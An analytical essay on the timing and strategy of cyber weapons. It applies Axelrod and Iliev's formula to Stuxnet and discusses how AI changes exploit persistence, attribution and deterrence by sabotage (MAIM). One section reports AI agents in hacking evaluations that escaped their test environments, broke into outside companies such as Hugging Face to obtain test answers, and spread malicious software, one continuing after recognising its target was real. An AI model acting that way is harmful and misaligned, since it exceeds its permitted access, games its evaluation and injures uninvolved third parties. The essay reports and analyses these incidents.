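*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) turned this choice into a formula based on two probabilities. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that a weapon will still work next year if its holder uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder doesn't use it. The holder knows the current stakes, but only the probability of each level of stakes in later years. Its best policy is to set a threshold, *T*, and use the weapon whenever the stakes reach it.

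Let *V* be the weapon's total expected value, *q* the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the discount on next year's gains. A holder that uses the weapon gains *G* and has a chance *S* of keeping it. A holder that waits gains nothing this year and has a chance *P* of keeping it. So

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV,

and solving for *V* gives

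V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)].

Suppose the stakes each year range from 1 to 6 and are set by the roll of a fair die. Suppose also that future gains count as much as present ones (*w* = 1) and that stealth is 0.5. The weapon is then worth the following amounts.

| Use the weapon when the stakes are at least | Value if persistence is 0.9 | Value if persistence is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
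| 2 | 7.69 | 6.90 |
| 3 | 8.18 | 6.43 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 5.56 |
| 5 | 7.86 | 4.23 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 2.40 |

If persistence is 0.9, the holder does best to wait for stakes of 4 or more, but if it is 0.6, the holder should use the weapon at once, whatever the stakes.

The difference comes from the expected loss from each use. Using the weapon lowers its chance of surviving the year from *P* to *S*, so the expected loss is (*P* − *S*) × *V*. At persistence 0.9, this is 0.4 × 8.33, or about 3.3, which is more than stakes of 3 but less than stakes of 4. At persistence 0.6, it is 0.1 × 7, or 0.7, which is less than the lowest stakes.

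The holder should be more patient when very large stakes are possible but rare. If the six levels of stakes were worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the holder should wait for stakes of at least 16 at persistence 0.9, and at least 4 at persistence 0.6. Axelrod and Iliev think international affairs look more like this, since a few events matter far more than the rest.

### How well the formula fits Stuxnet

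Axelrod and Iliev classify Stuxnet as a weapon with low persistence and comparatively good stealth. They infer the low persistence from its four zero-days and the stealth from its 17 months without detection. They also think the stakes were very high for the United States and Israel, because delaying Iran was worth much more before it could build a bomb than afterwards. A country in that position should use its weapon as soon as possible, and they conclude that the United States and Israel apparently did so.

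Axelrod and Iliev were probably right about Stuxnet's low persistence, but for the wrong reason. The first version to reach Natanz had no zero-days, and the flaws its makers added later were fairly durable. In a benchmark that Axelrod and Iliev cite, outsiders independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of browser flaws over three years. At that rate, a weapon that needed four separate flaws would still have had a persistence of about 0.93 to 0.96 a year. The attackers were much more likely to lose their insider, or to find that the plant's valves no longer matched their code.

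Stuxnet is a weak test of the formula because, if the stakes are already as high as they can be, the holder should use the weapon however persistent it is. Axelrod and Iliev also chose the values they put into the formula after the attack. A post on a University of Kent blog complained that anyone applying the formula has to guess some probabilities and measure things that cannot be measured, such as the effect of an attack.

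The formula still helps show which facts matter, including some that are easy to leave out of the gain. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the worm's escape broke a precedent against industrial sabotage and alerted the owners of power stations and factories to a real danger, consequences its makers may not have weighed properly. If retaliation and lost goodwill reduced the holder's gain from each use in the die example by 2, the best rule at persistence 0.6 would change from striking at once to waiting for stakes of 3 or more.

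### Why fast AI progress may encourage early use

Axelrod and Iliev argued that as the market in zero-days grows and people put more effort into finding flaws, somebody is more likely to rediscover a given flaw and sell it to the intended target. This lowers a weapon's persistence, the chance that it will still work if saved for later, and gives its holder a reason to use it sooner.

AI could have the same effect, and probably a stronger one. Anthropic's and OpenAI's discoveries of the same encryption weakness may be an early example. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix their own flaws. Even a small monthly risk of losing a weapon adds up. At 4 per cent a month, the weapon's persistence over a year is about 0.6, and a persistence of 0.9 requires a monthly risk below 1 per cent.

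AI may also lower stealth by helping victims to notice and analyse attacks. That alone is a reason to wait, because the holder becomes more likely to lose the weapon each time it is used. But it does not cancel the effect of lower persistence. If persistence in the die example fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and stealth fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the best rule would be to use the weapon at stakes of 2 or more, well below the original threshold of 4.

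The formula covers only the attacker's side, so it does not show that a state should hurry to use whatever its AI finds. If rivals are likely to find a flaw within a year, they may use it against the holder's own banks and power stations, so low persistence is also a reason to get the flaw fixed. Stuxnet's makers used the Windows shortcut flaw instead of getting it fixed, and criminals ended up exploiting it.

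### What rivals learn from an attack

Stuxnet's makers had to send their weapon to the target, and researchers eventually collected thousands of copies. An AI model can stay on its owner's servers and send commands from there. The victim may recover scripts and traces of the break-in, but not the model that produced them. The owner can then use the model to write different scripts for the next target.

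This advantage is much smaller at a site like Natanz, where a model on a distant server could not control anything behind the air gap. The attacker would have to either send in finished code, which others could capture as they captured Stuxnet, or put a copy of the model inside the plant, where whoever found the computer might get the whole capability.

Rivals can also learn from the result of an attack without seeing any code. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of China, which supplied 97 per cent of the world's rare-earth exports in September 2010, when it stopped shipments to Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev thought China had wasted a means of pressure that would have stayed useful for years. This judgment was premature, since China restricted rare-earth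 exports again in 2025, and many of its customers still depended on them even though they had known about this weakness since 2010.

Rivals would probably learn less from the exposure of a covert AI operation than they learned about sabotage by software from the exposure of Stuxnet. Before 2010, few people outside government took the danger to industrial controllers seriously, whereas AI companies already publish their models' scores on hacking tests. Rivals could still learn from a first use which of many possible applications works against a real opponent.

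### From one plant to any target

Stuxnet's payload was built for a single plant, but an AI system that is good at finding flaws can be used against a new target the same day. A state may easily lose the use of any one flaw and still keep the ability to find more. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, that ability has very high stealth, so its holder has reason to use it often, even when the stakes are small. A state might therefore use a general AI capability routinely, with much less attention from senior officials than Stuxnet received, a rare operation that a president reportedly reviewed every few weeks.

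The difference is smaller for physical sabotage. An AI system could shorten the programming and help interpret stolen documents, but somebody would still have to obtain the documents and test the attack on real equipment, as Stuxnet's makers did. General ability helps most with spying and attacks that just switch equipment off.

### A lead that may last only months

The United States and Israel had a long head start with Stuxnet. Triton, the later attack that most resembled it, came seven years after researchers exposed the worm. Leads in AI have been much shorter. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. They also thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, which would end the lead even if the United States had never used the new capability.

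Slow, deniable sabotage would be hard to complete in six months. After years of preparation, the makers of Stuxnet compiled its first speed-changing version in June 2009, and inspectors found 11 cascades out of service about seven months later. AI could shorten the preparation, but not the wait that made the damage look ordinary. A state with a short lead would have to attack faster and more conspicuously, or expect its rivals to have a similar capability before the operation ended.

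A short lead also makes the precedent more damaging to the state that sets it. Obama worried that others would follow the American example, but few could do so for years. A state that used a new AI capability in secret might have the same methods used against it within months of being found out.

### Working out who did it

Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attribution harder, because an advanced system could imitate another country's coding style and habits. AI that rewrote its tools for every operation would also leave analysts without shared code, which they used to link Duqu and Flame to Stuxnet.

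Besides the evidence in the code, people suspected the United States and Israel because few other states had both the skill and the motive to attack Natanz. Similarly, if only two or three countries have a new AI capability, one of them is likely to be behind any attack that needs it. The first use would therefore be easier to attribute than later ones, when many states have the capability.

People involved in a covert operation may also reveal it. Reporters learned most of what they know about Olympic Games from officials. A government using a company's AI might also have to rely on the company's engineers and records, which would give it more people to trust and more logs to protect.

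### The agents that left their test environments

Stuxnet spread to many computers whose owners had no part in the dispute over Natanz. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, can harm outsiders in a different way. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack when the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software around their isolated test environment and used it to reach the internet (OpenAI, 2026). They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and reported it publicly the week before OpenAI identified its own models as the source.

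OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found it only in late July. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

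The models differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Another considered that its target might be real, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and published a malicious software package. The package ran on 15 real computers in about an hour, including one at a security company the model had never heard of. The newest model broke into its target, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

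Anthropic describes these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend. It saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. Its description is fair for the runs in which the models had false information, but less fair for the run in which a model knew the company was real and continued. Anthropic also has an interest in the milder description. It has been discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

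Stuxnet's makers did not choose each computer it infected, but they wrote a check into the payload that kept it from acting on any plant unlike Natanz. An AI agent has no such check unless somebody adds one. The agents in these tests picked new targets because they seemed useful for the task, so the harm to outsiders came from the same ability that makes an agent valuable to an attacker.

A state might supervise its agents more closely than these companies did. But both companies had switched off some of the safeguards used in their public products to measure what the models could do, and a state planning an attack would have to do the same. A covert operation would also have fewer people watching it, and a government could not easily warn strangers that its agent had broken into their systems by mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic did warn those affected and now face possible penalties, while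 the governments behind Stuxnet warned nobody and have not been penalised. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Union could open investigations in December, with fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales.

### First use without an attack

The comparison with Stuxnet fails most seriously when a state uses a new AI capability without attacking anyone. Stuxnet's code was useful only against a target with centrifuges, but AI that is good at research can help its owner build better AI, which may be worth more than any act of sabotage. This use would have no victim to notice it and no code for outsiders to find. Axelrod and Iliev's formula also does not apply, because it assumes that using a weapon risks losing it, whereas using AI this way makes the capability stronger.

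Government agencies made Stuxnet and decided when to use it, whereas private companies build the leading AI models and sell access to them. A government may therefore not be the first to know what a new model can do, and may not have much time before the company releases it.

Rivals would still have reason to fear such a project, and they might try to sabotage the AI laboratory as Stuxnet sabotaged the enrichment plant at Natanz.

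### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states use this fear to restrain one another. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". They argue that a state with sole control of it could dominate every other state, and that a state which lost control of it could endanger everyone. Because rivals would be threatened in either case, they argue, those rivals would sabotage the project before either could happen.

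If every state expects this, none should dare to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They describe a ladder of measures from spying and covert sabotage, which they call "akin to Stuxnet", to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. In covert sabotage, hackers or insiders might quietly degrade a model's training so that it performs worse than its developers expected. States would also have to make it common knowledge that they were ready to act.

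Several critics doubt that states could tell when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as the plan requires. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the reasoning circular because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

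Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that states can draw at least one clear line, at the point where a large number of AI systems are designing their successors without human help. They expect that getting from there to superintelligence would take months or years, long enough for a rival to intervene. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out.

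This answers part of the objection, because a state can leave its threshold vague if its rival can still recognise an extreme case. It is harder to tell when AI research has become fully automated, because people hand over the work gradually and outsiders have to judge from a distance how much of it humans still do. American and Israeli intelligence disagreed about whether Iran was working on a bomb at all, even though inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

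Another dispute concerns escalation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. If leaders did believe it, he fears they would watch each other so nervously that a misunderstanding could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates these dangers, and that agreed steps and regular talks would reduce them. Their answer is reasonable if states would attack anyway. It is less convincing if, as Mazarr thinks, most leaders do not yet see AI as a reason to attack, because an official doctrine of sabotage might persuade them that it is.

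### Whether sabotage stops a determined programme

The critics' most testable claim is that sabotage only delays a project. MIRI cites Stuxnet, which it says probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. It expects AI developers to recover even more easily, because they monitor training closely and can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. It also reports that in war games, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly.

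The results at Natanz support this. The inspectors' figures suggest that Stuxnet delayed the programme by months, about six according to Axelrod and Iliev, but came nowhere near stopping it.

But the 11 per cent is poor evidence of how much damage sabotage can do, because Stuxnet's makers held back, probably to stay hidden. Even so, Langner thought the loss of every running centrifuge would have delayed Iran by no more than two years.

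AI projects are better targets than Natanz for two reasons. A centrifuge plant is easy to hide, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily. They also think states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years, whereas Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges. Wildeford and Delaney reply that developers could spread their work over many sites or build hardened ones. Hendrycks and Khoja would count the time and money this takes as a success, since a project that spends its budget on protection has less for research.

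A delay of a few months might also matter more in AI. Nobody was racing Iran to enrich uranium, so losing three months changed little. If two states are six months apart, a saboteur that delays the leader by three months halves its lead. Sabotage could therefore be worthwhile for a state that only wants to catch up, even if it cannot stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, hope to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can verify each other's conduct. Stuxnet is no evidence that covert sabotage can do that.

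MAIM's proponents compared it to America's continuing effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. Iran is not known to have built a bomb, so that effort may have worked up to a point. But it included sanctions, a negotiated agreement and open war, and nobody can show how much the secret part contributed.

Fast16 is the closest historical match for secretly sabotaging a model's training, since it gave engineers false results that they could mistake for their own failure. It suggests that such an attack can stay hidden for a very long time. It can't be used to estimate how much delay an attack would cause, because no outsider knows whether Fast16 slowed anyone down. If Symantec is right that the engineers went back to older software, an AI developer might also go back to an earlier copy of a model.

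### Whether secret sabotage can deter

A government can be deterred only if it knows that it faces a threat and how to avoid it. Iran knew neither while Stuxnet was working as intended. Iranian managers had no reason to think that stopping enrichment would stop the breakages. Likewise, fast16 could not deter anyone while no one outside the operation understood it.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it never learns who is responsible. They are right that a victim need not identify the saboteur, but it does have to know that it is being sabotaged. Iran learned in 2010 that it was being sabotaged, and it kept expanding its nuclear programme. After the 2021 explosion at Natanz, it began enriching uranium to a higher level. Iran may have been unusually stubborn, and sabotage that has already happened is not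 quite the same as a threat made in advance. Still, the best-known campaign of covert sabotage against a strategic programme provides no example of deterrence.

A government that denies its sabotage also has trouble bargaining with the victim. To deter, it must be able to promise that the attacks will stop if the victim gives way, but it cannot openly promise to end attacks it denies. It could make the promise privately, but that would admit its role to the victim, who might publish the message.

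A state also can't easily prove its threat in advance. It can parade missiles without making them useless, but if it shows a rival how it would break into a laboratory, the rival will fix the vulnerability. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the demonstration is a use with very low stealth. A state could instead point to past successes, as the American military did when it spoke openly about its cyber operations against Iran in 2026. Others would then believe that it had such a capability, but not necessarily one that worked against them.

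A visible attack by a deniable group, like Predatory Sparrow's on the Iranian steel plants, is a possible compromise. A similar attack on a data centre would be a clearer warning than a model that trained badly for no apparent reason, but it would come closer to the open confrontation that covert sabotage is supposed to avoid. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

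Some of the critics would rather make sabotage less useful than threaten it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks. Mazarr combines resilience with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Such promises would be hard to verify, as Stuxnet and fast16 show. Their makers designed them so that the damage would look like the result of faulty machines or mistaken physics. A government that knows this history may suspect its rival whenever an important training run fails, even if nobody sabotaged it.
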